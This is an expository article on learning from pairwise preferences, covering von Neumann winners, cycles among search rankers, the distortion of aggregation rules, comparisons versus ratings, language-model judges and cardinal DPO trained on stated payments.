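With three actions in a cycle, each action's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. In the cyclic example, the entries of P are 0.2 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.8 for C over A. A therefore gets a weight of 0.4, B gets 0.8 and C gets 0.2, which scale to probabilities of 2/7, 4/7 and 1/7. C is the Borda winner but receives the smallest share. Because C beats A so often, the mixture needs a lot of B, the only action that beats C, to keep C from beating the mixture more than half the time. Against A, the mixture wins with probability 2/7 × 0.5 + 4/7 × 0.4 + 1/7 × 0.9 = 0.5, and it also ties with B and C.

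Voting theorists call the same object a maximal lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) credits the idea to Fishburn in 1984, and an earlier version that used only majorities to Kreweras in 1965. According to *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), Brandl and colleagues proved in 2016 that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting rule that satisfies a certain pair of consistency conditions.

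### From actions to policies

The four definitions carry over to policies once we know how often one policy beats another. Dudík and colleagues treat each policy as if it were an action and hold a duel between two policies, π and ρ, as follows. Draw a context, let each policy choose its action there, and compare the two actions. The expected outcome is

M(π,ρ) = E[P(π(x), ρ(x))],

where the average is over contexts and, if preferences vary within a context, over preference matrices too. M has one row and one column for every policy in Π. Like P, it is antisymmetric: M(ρ,π) = −M(π,ρ). In the three-query example, M(always A, always B) = (1 − 1 + 1)/3 = 1/3, which corresponds to a winning probability of 2/3.

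A von Neumann winner for M is a probability distribution over policies. The learner draws a policy from it and takes the action that policy chooses. With the three constant policies, the von Neumann winner assigns each probability 1/3, and it wins half of its duels against any of them.

This guarantee covers only opponents in the policy class. The uniform mixture of the constant policies would lose five times out of six to the policy that picks the favourite for each query. The guarantee is also an average over contexts, so the mixture may do badly on one query and make up for it on others. But if Π contains every possible policy, an opponent can choose the best reply in each context separately, so a von Neumann winner must win at least half the time in every context that can occur.

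Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*, use this stricter version to compare language models. For each prompt, their method estimates which models a population of users prefers to which others, then predicts the solution of that prompt's game. The stricter version requires stronger assumptions. Saha and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability*, point out that without realizability a learner cannot in general match the best reply in every context, though it can always learn to do as well as the best policy in a finite class.

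### Why a von Neumann winner always exists

The proof treats M as the payoff table of a game. It requires a finite policy class and an antisymmetric M, but not transitivity.

1. **Set up the game.** Ann chooses a distribution w over policies and Bob chooses a distribution u. They each draw a policy, the two policies duel, and Ann's expected payoff is wᵀMu = Σ_π Σ_ρ w(π)·M(π,ρ)·u(ρ). Bob's payoff is the negative of hers, which makes the game zero-sum.
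2. **Apply the minimax theorem.** Suppose Ann has to announce w before Bob chooses. The best payoff she can secure is max_w min_u wᵀMu. If Bob has to announce first, she gets min_u max_w wᵀMu. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that these two numbers are equal in every finite zero-sum game. The common number v is the value of the game.
3. **Show that the value is zero.** Antisymmetry means that wᵀMu = −uᵀMw, so Ann and Bob face the same problem with the signs reversed. If Ann can secure v by announcing first, Bob can also secure v by announcing first, which leaves Ann with −v. The minimax theorem says that she gets v in that case as well. So v = −v, and v must be 0.
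4. **Read off the winner.** Let w\* be a distribution with which Ann secures 0. Her payoff is at least 0 whatever Bob does, including when he puts all his probability on a single policy ρ. Therefore Σ_π w\*(π)·M(π,ρ) ≥ 0 for every ρ, which is the definition of a von Neumann winner.

If a Condorcet winner exists, it is the only von Neumann winner. Any distribution that puts weight on other policies would lose to the Condorcet winner, because those policies lose to it and it only ties with itself.

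For a few actions with known preferences, linear programming finds w\*. With a million policies, M has a trillion entries, so learners need to find an approximate winner without writing M down. If every entry of an estimated antisymmetric matrix is within ε of the matching entry of M, the estimated winner still beats each policy with probability at least 1/2 − ε/2.

The Copeland winner lacks this stability. Busa-Fekete and colleagues note that when a preference probability is close to 1/2, a tiny change can reverse the result and reorder the Copeland scores. A learner may then need an arbitrarily large number of duels to find the right order. They describe a modified version that ignores differences below a chosen tolerance.

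### Adding copies of an action

Adding a copy of an action shouldn't change which action is best, because the copy gives the learner nothing new to offer. Voting theorists call this requirement independence of clones. Dudík and colleagues consider it especially important for contextual learning, where a policy class may contain many policies that behave identically. For instance, two decision trees with different branches can make the same choice for every query.

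Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each has one win, so all three are Copeland winners. Now add A′, an exact copy of A. C beats both A and A′, so it has two wins, while A, A′ and B have one each. Duplicating an action that C beats has made C the only Copeland winner. C also becomes the only Borda winner, because all three actions started with an average win probability of 1/2 and C's is now 2/3, higher than any other action's.

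Counting ties differently does not solve the problem. Dudík and colleagues try three ways of counting a tie between copies in a larger version of this example, where the three actions also beat several weaker ones. The set of winners depends on the method, but it never includes B, which was one of the winners before the duplication.

Before the duplication, the von Neumann winner gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. Afterwards, B and C still have 1/3 each, and A and A′ share the remaining 1/3 in any proportion, so the chance of showing A's results is unchanged.

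This protection applies only to exact copies. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that near-copies can change a maximal lottery however close they are to the original. For example, if A′ beats A 50.1% of the time and is otherwise identical, A′ takes all of A's probability. This change hardly matters to users because the two actions are almost the same.

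### An action that wins most often but gets no weight

The von Neumann winner can give zero probability to both the Copeland winner and the Borda winner. Dudík and colleagues show this with a matrix of five actions, converted to probabilities in the table below. Each entry is the chance that the row action beats the column action. "Wins" counts the opponents that an action beats more than half the time, and "Average" is its mean chance of winning against the other four.

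| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Wins | Average | von Neumann weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.025 | 2 | 0.444 | 1/3 |
| **2** | 0.25 | – | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.538 | 1/3 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0.25 | – | 0.40 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.538 | 1/3 |
| **4** | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.60 | – | 0.75 | 3 | 0.550 | 0 |
| **5** | 0.975 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | 1 | 0.431 | 0 |

Action 4 beats three of the other four actions and has the highest average win probability, so it is both the Copeland and the Borda winner. But it loses to action 1 three times out of four. An equal mixture of actions 1, 2 and 3 ties with each of those three, beats action 4 with probability 0.517 and beats action 5 with probability 0.508.

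Whether action 4 or the mixture is better depends on the opponent. Action 4 has the best record against an opponent that picks one of the other four actions at random. The mixture is safer if the opponent may be any action, including the one most likely to beat it. But the mixture's margins over actions 4 and 5 are small, and it can draw a very weak action, such as action 1, which action 5 would beat 97.5% of the time.

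### How often search rankers form cycles

*Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) measured how common cycles are among 136 search rankers. Each ranker sorts documents by a single feature from a Microsoft dataset, such as PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it. Expert annotators had judged how relevant the documents were to a set of queries.

A program simulated the clicks, running 400,000 comparisons for each of the 9,180 pairs of rankers. In each comparison, it drew a query at random, interleaved the two rankers' result lists, and generated clicks from the relevance judgments. The simulated users were "informational", meaning that they wanted to learn about several sides of a topic and tended to keep reading after finding a good document. Zoghi and colleagues then drew 10,000 random subsets of the rankers at each size from 1 to 136 and counted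 how many had a Condorcet winner. The share fell rapidly as the subsets grew, and the full set had none.

*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) gives an example from the same data. In one subset of 16 rankers, three rankers each beat 14 of the other 15. Each lost only once, and the three comparisons among them account for all three losses, so they must beat one another in a cycle. The von Neumann winner of this subset mixes those three and gives the other 13 zero probability.

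Dudík and colleagues repeated the experiment and examined more than a million preference matrices drawn from the 136 rankers. No von Neumann winner spread its probability over more than five rankers, even in large sets where it could have used dozens. The vast majority used one or three, and fewer than 0.03% used five. An even number would require an exact coincidence among the margins.

The winners also agreed more often than the invented examples might suggest. In the tests by Zoghi and colleagues, the von Neumann winner included at least one Copeland winner in 99.94% of the matrices. It included the Borda winner in 78%, while the Borda and Copeland winners coincided in only 51%. In this dataset, choosing between Borda and the other two definitions mattered far more than choosing between Copeland and von Neumann.

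How common cycles are depends on the simulated user. With users who look for one particular page, or idealised users who examine every document, the full set of 136 rankers has a Condorcet winner. Dudík and colleagues consider the informational user more realistic than the idealised one, but neither experiment used real clicks. The policy class was also narrow because every ranker relied on one feature. As in the three-query example, a ranker that combined several features might beat all the others, so the results do not show that users' preferences for any particular query are cyclic.

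### Objections to a random answer

A von Neumann winner may give two people different answers to the same question purely by chance. An operator may find that hard to defend, and knowing that the mixture is unbeaten on average will not reassure a user who gets action 1 from the five-action table.

Defenders can reply that the von Neumann winner randomises only when no single action beats all the others. In that case, if there are no ties, every action loses to at least one alternative, and always choosing the same one means breaking the cycle at an arbitrary point. A dueling learner also has to vary its actions to learn, so randomising is not an extra burden during training.

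Munos and colleagues add that a mixture can respond smoothly when the population changes. Their example has three types of user. Type 1 prefers answer 2 to answer 1, type 2 prefers answer 1 to answer 3, and type 3 prefers answer 3 to answer 2. Each type is indifferent between the other pairs. If 30.3% of users are of type 1 and 34.8% are of each of the other types, the von Neumann winner gives answers 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3%. If type 1 instead makes up 36.3%, the probabilities become 31.8%, 31.8% and 36.3%. Under the same change, a policy that maximises a fitted Bradley–Terry score switches from always giving answer 1 to always giving answer 2.

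This smoothness depends on the cycle, and the von Neumann winner does not generally give each group its share. With only two answers, it gives everyone the one that most users prefer, so if support for an answer falls from 51% to 49%, the policy switches completely to the other.

An operator who dislikes randomness has other options. Ma and colleagues treat all models with positive probability as a set of winners, so the operator could pick the cheapest. But the guarantee holds for the mixture, not for each model in it, as action 1 shows. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, some voting rules without randomness, such as ranked pairs and split cycle, also choose the Condorcet winner when there is one and are not affected by clones. If two groups of voters separately accept the same outcome, we would expect them to accept it when they vote together, but these rules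 can violate that condition. A 1978 theorem shows that no rule returning a set of winners can always satisfy it and also choose every Condorcet winner, while maximal lotteries do both.

### Does it matter how much people care?

All four definitions depend on how often one action beats another, not on how much users care. Suppose 51% of users value answer A at 0.6 and answer B at 0.5, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone reliably picks the answer they value more, A wins 51% of the duels and is the Condorcet winner, even though its average value is 0.306 and B's is 0.745.

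People's inconsistency can help select the answer with the higher average value. Suppose each user follows their own Bradley–Terry model and prefers a to b with probability σ(λ(u(a) − u(b))), where u(a) is the value the user places on answer a and λ sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. With λ = 100, A still wins 51% of the time. With λ = 5, users who slightly prefer A choose it only 62% of the time, while those who strongly prefer B almost always choose B. B then wins 68% of all duels, and every definition selects B, which has the higher average value.

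*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines the distortion of a rule as the highest achievable average value divided by the average value of the rule's choice, in the worst case over all populations whose values lie between 0 and 1. If each user supplies one comparison, no rule can have a distortion below (λ/2)·(1 + e^−λ)/(1 − e^−λ), however many users take part. For λ = 5 this is about 2.5, so no rule can guarantee more than about 39% of the best average value. As λ approaches 0, the bound falls to 1, which would mean no loss.

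For large λ, the von Neumann winner's distortion is about λ/2, which matches the lower bound. The Borda winner's distortion is at least about λ, twice as large, and Gölz and colleagues prove only that it grows no faster than λ². The objection is therefore correct about what the von Neumann winner can miss, but no other rule applied to the same comparisons would have a better worst case. To do better, the learner needs information that single comparisons do not contain, such as several answers from each user or a rating of how much better one option is. The result also concerns only the worst case and the average value, so it does not show that the von Neumann winner is best for a typical population, or for someone who cares more about the users served worst.

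## Are comparisons better evidence than ratings?

Ratings could show how much people care, which a single duel does not. The usual argument for duels is that people compare two options more consistently than they rate one on an absolute scale. A user may hesitate between 6 and 8 out of 10 for a page of search results and still be sure that it is better than another page. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927.

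The argument combines three claims about bias, noise and information. If a strict annotator rates the newest pages and a lenient one rates the most visited pages, the average ratings are biased because they reflect the annotators as well as the pages. When one person compares two pages, their strictness affects both and cancels out. Noise is the variation in one person's answers. Someone might give a page a 6 today and an 8 tomorrow, yet choose the same winner in a comparison on both days. Ratings seem to give more information per label, since a score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values and a comparison has only two outcomes.

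Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, point out that the argument that ratings can never be worse evidence than comparisons works only if people compare two things by first scoring each one. According to this argument, anyone with two ratings can check which is higher, so the pair seems to contain everything a comparison does. It relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem stating that no manipulation of data can add information about whatever produced them. The researchers tested whether people do compare by scoring, using seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each task, they randomly assigned 100 people to give either numbers or comparisons, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

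| Task | Error, direct comparisons | Error, converted numbers | Median time, comparisons | Median time, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
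| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had lower error than ratings in all seven tasks, by 2 to 29 percentage points. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, "error" means how often people disagreed with one another. The times are for a whole task, so comparisons may have been faster partly because people had fewer answers to give.

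### Ratings that distort the scores

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems*, analyse what rating errors do to a learner. Their setting is an offline contextual bandit, in which the learner receives a fixed dataset and must choose a policy without collecting more. Older models of ratings add a constant bias and normally distributed noise to each action's true score. If the bias is large enough to make the second-best action look best, no amount of data can correct the mistake. Ji and colleagues instead write a rating as

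rating = h(r, ε),

where r is the true score, ε is normally distributed noise and h is a function that the learner doesn't know. The average rating must rise with r, so the best action still has the highest average. But it need not rise evenly, and the noise may be larger for some scores than for others. In their main example, scores lie between 0 and 1 and

h(r, ε) = r² + r²·ε|ε|.

An action with a true score of r therefore receives an average rating of r², so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.3 becomes 0.09. Ji and colleagues intend this to represent opinionated annotators who are especially harsh on poor answers. The noise grows with the score. Extreme ratings are also more common than under a normal distribution, because ε|ε| has heavier tails than ε.

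The learner uses a standard cautious algorithm that averages each action's ratings, subtracts a larger penalty for actions with fewer ratings, and picks the action with the highest result. The penalty is meant to keep one lucky rating from deciding the choice. Ji and colleagues prove that the algorithm can fail under partial coverage, where the data include the best actions but may contain few ratings of the others. If the learner knows only the variance of the noise, its expected shortfall in score can stay at a constant fraction of the scale.

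Their proof uses a single context with n ratings and n² actions. About half of the ratings go to the best action, and the rest are spread over so many others that each gets at most one or two. Among hundreds of actions with a single rating, a few receive an extremely high one, and a penalty based on variance alone is too small to cancel it. In this worst case, 1,000 ratings have to cover a million actions. If the set of actions is fixed, every action in the data eventually accumulates many ratings. Ji and colleagues also prove that the shortfall shrinks if the learner knows the full distribution of the noise and has enough ratings of each action in the data.

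When the data cover all actions equally, the distortion in the ratings still limits learning. For the r² example, Ji and colleagues give a lower bound on the shortfall of order n^(−1/4). If people instead make comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry, a pessimistic form of maximum likelihood has a shortfall of order n^(−1/2). Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as much data at the first rate and four times as much at the second.

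The rate is slow because squaring shrinks the differences between scores at the bottom of the scale. The table shows how many ratings of each action it takes for the gap between two averages to be twice its standard error, if ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5.

| True scores | Average ratings under r² | Ratings per action, no distortion | Ratings per action, r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0 and 0.01 | 200 | 20,000 |
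| 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.2025 and 0.3025 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 and 1 | 0.81 and 1 | 200 | 55 |

The distortion thus makes it harder to choose among poor actions and easier to choose among good ones. The proof by Ji and colleagues places both scores near 0.5, where squaring does not shrink small gaps, so a learner could soon detect a gap of order n^(−1/4) from the ratings. Their rate is therefore better read as a warning about low scores with fixed-size noise than as a general result about r² ratings.

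Although the rate for comparisons is favourable, the bound also contains a large constant factor, which grows exponentially with the square root of the number of context–action pairs. For 100 pairs and scores between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000. The curvature constant κ for scores in that range is only about 5, so much of the factor probably comes from the method of proof.

### Comparisons with the same distortion

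So far the ratings have been distorted and the comparisons have not. Ji and colleagues therefore also study comparisons that follow Bradley–Terry with the distorted scores in place of the true ones. In the r² example, people would choose between two actions as if a score of 0.3 were 0.09. The test case has one context and two actions, whose average ratings lie between 0 and 1. Let n_rate and n_pref be the numbers of ratings and comparisons needed to identify the better action with a given confidence, and let σ² describe the variance of the rating noise. Their result is

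n_rate / n_pref < 0.25σ².

Ratings then need fewer samples whenever σ² is at most 4. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2, twice the width of the scale, so the theorem's condition holds in almost any realistic case.

The threshold of 4 is too generous to ratings, because the ratio compares two sufficient sample sizes that come from loose bounds. A normal approximation gives a closer estimate when the gap Δ between the average ratings is small:

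- With n ratings split evenly between the actions, the standard error of the estimated gap is 2σ/√n. The better action leads by Δ√n/(2σ) standard errors.
- With n duels, the better action wins with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4, and the standard error of its share of wins is 1/(2√n). It leads by Δ√n/2 standard errors.

The two leads are equal when n_rate/n_pref = σ², so with equal numbers of ratings and duels, the break-even point is near σ² = 1. If ratings are reasonably precise, far fewer of them are needed. With a gap of 0.2 and a rating standard deviation of 0.3, about 24 ratings identify the better action 95% of the time, compared with about 270 duels.

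Duels do badly here because Bradley–Terry scores between 0 and 1 imply that people prefer the best possible action to the worst only 73% of the time. In that model, a person's impression of each action has a random error with a variance of about 1.64. If ratings had the same error, 100 duels would be as informative as 164 ratings, but people would have to look at 200 actions instead of 164. Which method takes less time would depend on how long people spend reading and how long they spend deciding.

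Shah and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for normally distributed noise. Under both methods, the error in the estimated scores shrinks at the same rate as labels accumulate, so the better method is the one with sufficiently low noise. They advise collecting a few labels of each kind on items with known answers before choosing. Ji and colleagues infer from the practical success of preference-based training that people err less when they compare than when they rate. That success could have other causes, so studies that measure both kinds of error directly are better evidence.

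### How much one label contains

Ji and colleagues allow ratings to take any value, but many rating scales have only five or seven points. If an annotator gives two pages a 4, a direct comparison can still show which is better. *Ranking Items from Discrete Ratings* (2025) studies users whose personal thresholds between points are unknown. It concludes that a fine-grained ranking takes fewer comparisons than ratings, even without random errors.

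The difference between comparisons and ratings can also be small. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) reports simulations in which comparisons, ratings and a mixture of the two recovered the hidden scores about equally well for the same budget, with a slight edge for comparisons. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one model on ratings of how well captions fit images and another on the same number of comparisons. The rank correlation with people's average ratings was 0.812 for the model trained on ratings and 0.804 for the one trained on comparisons.

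A comparison can also record how much better the winner is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) proves that graded labels, such as "slightly better", give tighter guarantees from limited data than a bare choice, if the grades are right on average. The extra effort may be modest. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), asking people how much they would pay for the better answer added roughly 6–10% to the time per label.

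### People who used both methods

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three answers, which it was told to make excellent, good and intermediate in respects such as depth and precision. A lawyer either compared the three answers in pairs or scored each with a rubric, a list of criteria that add or subtract points. Lawyers chose the answer intended to be better in 66.9% of the comparisons. With the rubric, they scored it higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.92 minutes for a comparison and 4.73 minutes for a rubric score.

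Combining the lawyers' judgments widened the gap. With about 17 comparisons for each pair of quality levels, the recovered order had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with 0.150 for rubrics. Many criteria did not distinguish between the answers, and about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion comparisons were ties. The result is therefore better evidence about detailed checklists than about a single overall rating. It also depends on the instructions to the model having produced what lawyers mean by quality.

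Studies can also test the two methods by measuring how well judges agree, which does not require an intended order. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings by both methods, with five experts for each of three categories. Agreement between the experts' rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings from 1 to 5. Each expert made 612 comparisons but only 50 ratings for each aspect of quality, which could explain the difference. However, Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments. They still used the ratings that experts agreed on to place the results on a common scale.

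The gain was smaller for professional translators. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) tested three methods in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*. For each passage, the same three translators used all three methods. An agreement score of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Method | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
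| Mark errors in one translation at a time | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Choose the better of two translations | 0.238 | 0.240 |
| Mark errors in two translations side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |

Asking translators to choose the better of two translations barely improved agreement over having them mark errors in single translations, though it cost about a third less. Agreement improved more when translators saw two translations together and still marked errors in detail. They were then much more likely to mark the same error in both. Some of the benefit of comparing may therefore come from seeing the alternative, which a rating method can also provide.

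Two smaller studies also found that comparisons saved time. In *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), five people took about 13.9 seconds per comparison of paintings and 25.3 seconds per rating, but agreement was higher with comparisons for some of them and lower for others. The eight people in the caption study by Minni and colleagues were faster and agreed more on average when they compared.

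Ratings and comparisons can also give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and separate comparisons for 500 pairs of chatbot answers. The results differed for about 59% of the pairs. In most of these cases, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The two methods gave opposite winners for only 14% of all pairs.

Bansal and colleagues then trained one scoring model on ratings and another on comparisons, both collected from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared the chosen answers with a reference system's, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0. A test that uses comparisons may therefore favour a system trained on comparisons, so it is a poor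 way to decide between the two methods.

### Length and order

In *JudgmentBench*, the better answers were usually also longer. Yang and colleagues collected 300 further comparisons after rewriting the weaker answer to reverse which of the two was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the better answers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the 66.9% win rate would fall to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics. A thorough legal answer may need more words, so the lawyers were not necessarily biased. The estimate assumes that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it, and the check did not cover rubric scores. Bansal and colleagues found no difference in average length between preferred and rejected answers, but their answers were short.

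The order in which people see or hear two answers can bias their comparison. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports a strong recency bias, a tendency to favour the later answer, for both text and audio. Researchers can adjust numerical ratings for this effect afterwards, but in comparisons they cannot tell which answers won because they came second. Randomising the order keeps the bias from favouring either action on average, but the bias still decides some close duels.

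### Language models as judges

Developers often use language models in place of human annotators, and these models can be easier to mislead when they compare answers than when they score them separately. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) recorded which of two chatbot answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when the model compared the answers and 9% when it scored each one separately. The study tested four open models, all now old.

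In a second test, the answers followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The models gave them equal scores 85–93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. This supports scoring answers separately when they are equal. But a judge that rarely switches is not necessarily accurate, since a model that gave every answer the same score would never switch.

When the answers differ in quality, comparisons have done better. Yang and colleagues tested eight model judges on the legal tasks, and all eight identified the better answer more often by comparing than by using the rubrics. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from comparisons, found that model judges were 7–10 percentage points more accurate when comparing, with a wider gap for the stronger judge. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews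 earlier work and reports that comparisons agree better with human judgments but are more sensitive to wordiness, tone and position. Separate scores are more vulnerable to answers written to fool the judge. The results may be mixed because placing two answers side by side makes every difference more noticeable, whether or not it matters.

The damage from a judge's mistakes also depends on which comparisons it gets wrong. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, reversing 25% of the comparisons at random made training collapse. Reversing the same share had little effect when the reversals were on near-ties or came from a bias towards one position.

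## What do comparisons leave undetermined?

Suppose each annotator always picks the answer they value more. Their choices still do not show whether an improvement in one context outweighs a loss in another, or whether a benefit to some people outweighs a loss to others. Both questions depend on how much better one answer is than the other, but a duel records only which answer won.

### Trade-offs between contexts

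In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum compare two language models on three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, and model B has slightly better spelling and style on the other two prompts.

| Prompt | Better model | Value of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Medical question | A | 100 |
| Second prompt | B | 0.2 |
| Third prompt | B | 0.2 |

B wins two of the three duels, but its two advantages total only 0.4 units, while A's medical advantage is worth 100. It would take 500 of the small improvements to balance the medical one. If the medical improvement were worth only 0.1, each duel would have the same winner, but B would be the better model.

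To compare the two models' totals, the learner needs the size of the gap between two answers on one prompt relative to the gap on another. The unknown offset in each context doesn't affect this comparison because it changes both totals equally.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the best policy from comparisons of this kind, however many it receives. They assume that a developer has consistent preferences over whole models. Under standard axioms, this means that the developer ranks models by a sum of scores across prompts. The proof has four steps:

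1. Take two policies that differ on two prompts. One gives the better answer to the medical prompt, and the other gives the better answer to a question about style.
2. Imagine two developers who agree on the better answer to every prompt. One cares more about medicine and the other about style, so they prefer different policies.
3. Both developers label every pair of answers in the same way. The algorithm therefore receives the same data from each and chooses the same policy for both.
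4. That policy is the wrong one for one of the developers.

The theorem matters when no feasible policy is best in every context, as with a search engine that must use one ordering for all queries. It would not matter if the developer could train a model with A's medical answer and B's other two answers, because that model would be best on every prompt and comparisons would be enough to find it.

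Language models may be too, because their capacity is limited and developers usually keep them close to the original model during training. Whitfill and Slocum looked for signs of this while training a model with DPO (direct preference optimization), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate scoring model. The overall loss fell, but 27 of the 100 validation examples they tracked had a higher loss than before training. This pattern fits a trade-off between prompts, although noisy labels or overfitting could also produce it.

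The theorem also assumes that every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. An annotator could instead compare across prompts and say whether correcting the medical error matters more than both improvements in style, which would identify the better model. This is difficult at scale. Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to decide which of two general-purpose models they prefer.

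### Can winning frequencies show importance?

The Bradley–Terry model appears to solve the problem by inferring score differences from the randomness in people's choices. If one point of score had the same value on every prompt, we could compare policies by adding up these differences.

The argument requires people's choices to become more consistent as the stakes rise, and at the same rate for every kind of prompt. Whitfill and Slocum give the counterexample of an obvious spelling mistake. Nearly everyone picks the corrected version, just as nearly everyone picks safe medical advice over dangerous advice. If the better answer wins 99% of the time in both cases, Bradley–Terry assigns both pairs the same difference in reward, log 99, or about 4.6. The frequency reflects how easily people recognise the better answer, which can have little to do with how much the choice matters.

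Most datasets also contain only one label for each pair of answers, so they do not show how often the same answer would win if the comparison were repeated. A scoring model can partly make up for this by combining labels from similar prompts, as the linear model with shared features does. But this only improves the estimate of how often an answer wins, and the spelling mistake and the dangerous advice would still receive the same score difference.

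### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked annotators how much they would pay, out of a fixed budget, to replace the worse answer with the better one. If w is the stated amount for replacing answer a with answer b, they fit scores that minimise the sum of

(r(x,b) − r(x,a) − w)².

They prove that with enough accurate amounts, covering all prompts and answers, maximising the fitted scores finds the best feasible policy.

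Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers, taken from the chatbot comparison site Chatbot Arena and a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. Naming an amount added about 6–10% to the time per label. One pair had a high value, 6.34 after rescaling. Its rejected answer to a question about data structures was only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a value of 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly, but one was more formal and informative.

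The researchers compared ordinary DPO with a cardinal version that fits the stated amounts. On held-out pairs, the cardinal version's squared error in predicting the amounts was 55.92% lower, so the amounts contain a pattern that a model can learn. However, the comparison favours the cardinal version because only that version was trained to predict amounts. The researchers also argue against Bradley–Terry on the grounds that the amounts have thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This is weak evidence, because Bradley–Terry describes the randomness within one pair, not the spread of values across pairs.

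A more direct test used pairs of policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could say which whole policy they preferred. In 401 cases, cardinal DPO put more weight on the preferred policy 90.27% of the time and ordinary DPO 83.29%. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, cardinal DPO succeeded 91.67% of the time and ordinary DPO 33.33%. These rates add up to more than 100% because either choice counts as correct when the labeller is indifferent. Comparisons alone were usually sufficient, but they often failed when the size of the differences mattered.

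The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter language model in a simulation where an existing scoring model supplied the true values. The cardinal version improved the average score about 50% more than DPO did, and did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000. This was a best case because the labels gave the exact score differences. The researchers then repeated the training with the human data.

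| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.80% | 5.9% |

Cardinal DPO did better on the important answers and worse on style, as we would expect if the amounts gave the important answers more weight in training, but it did not get more answers right overall. Its gain on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms, but both models lost at least 94% of the time.

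Stated payments are hypothetical, so people may name amounts they would not actually pay. Exaggerating every amount by the same factor would leave the ranking of policies unchanged, but exaggerating more for medical questions than for style would distort the trade-off between them. The method also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same however much a person has already spent. Finally, an annotator who doesn't notice a dangerous error will not offer to pay for its correction.

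Graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" are a less demanding compromise. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) treats the grades as ordered categories, and its models predict a held-out grade to within one level about 85% of the time. But the order of the grades does not determine how many slight improvements equal one large one, and a trade-off between prompts requires that information.

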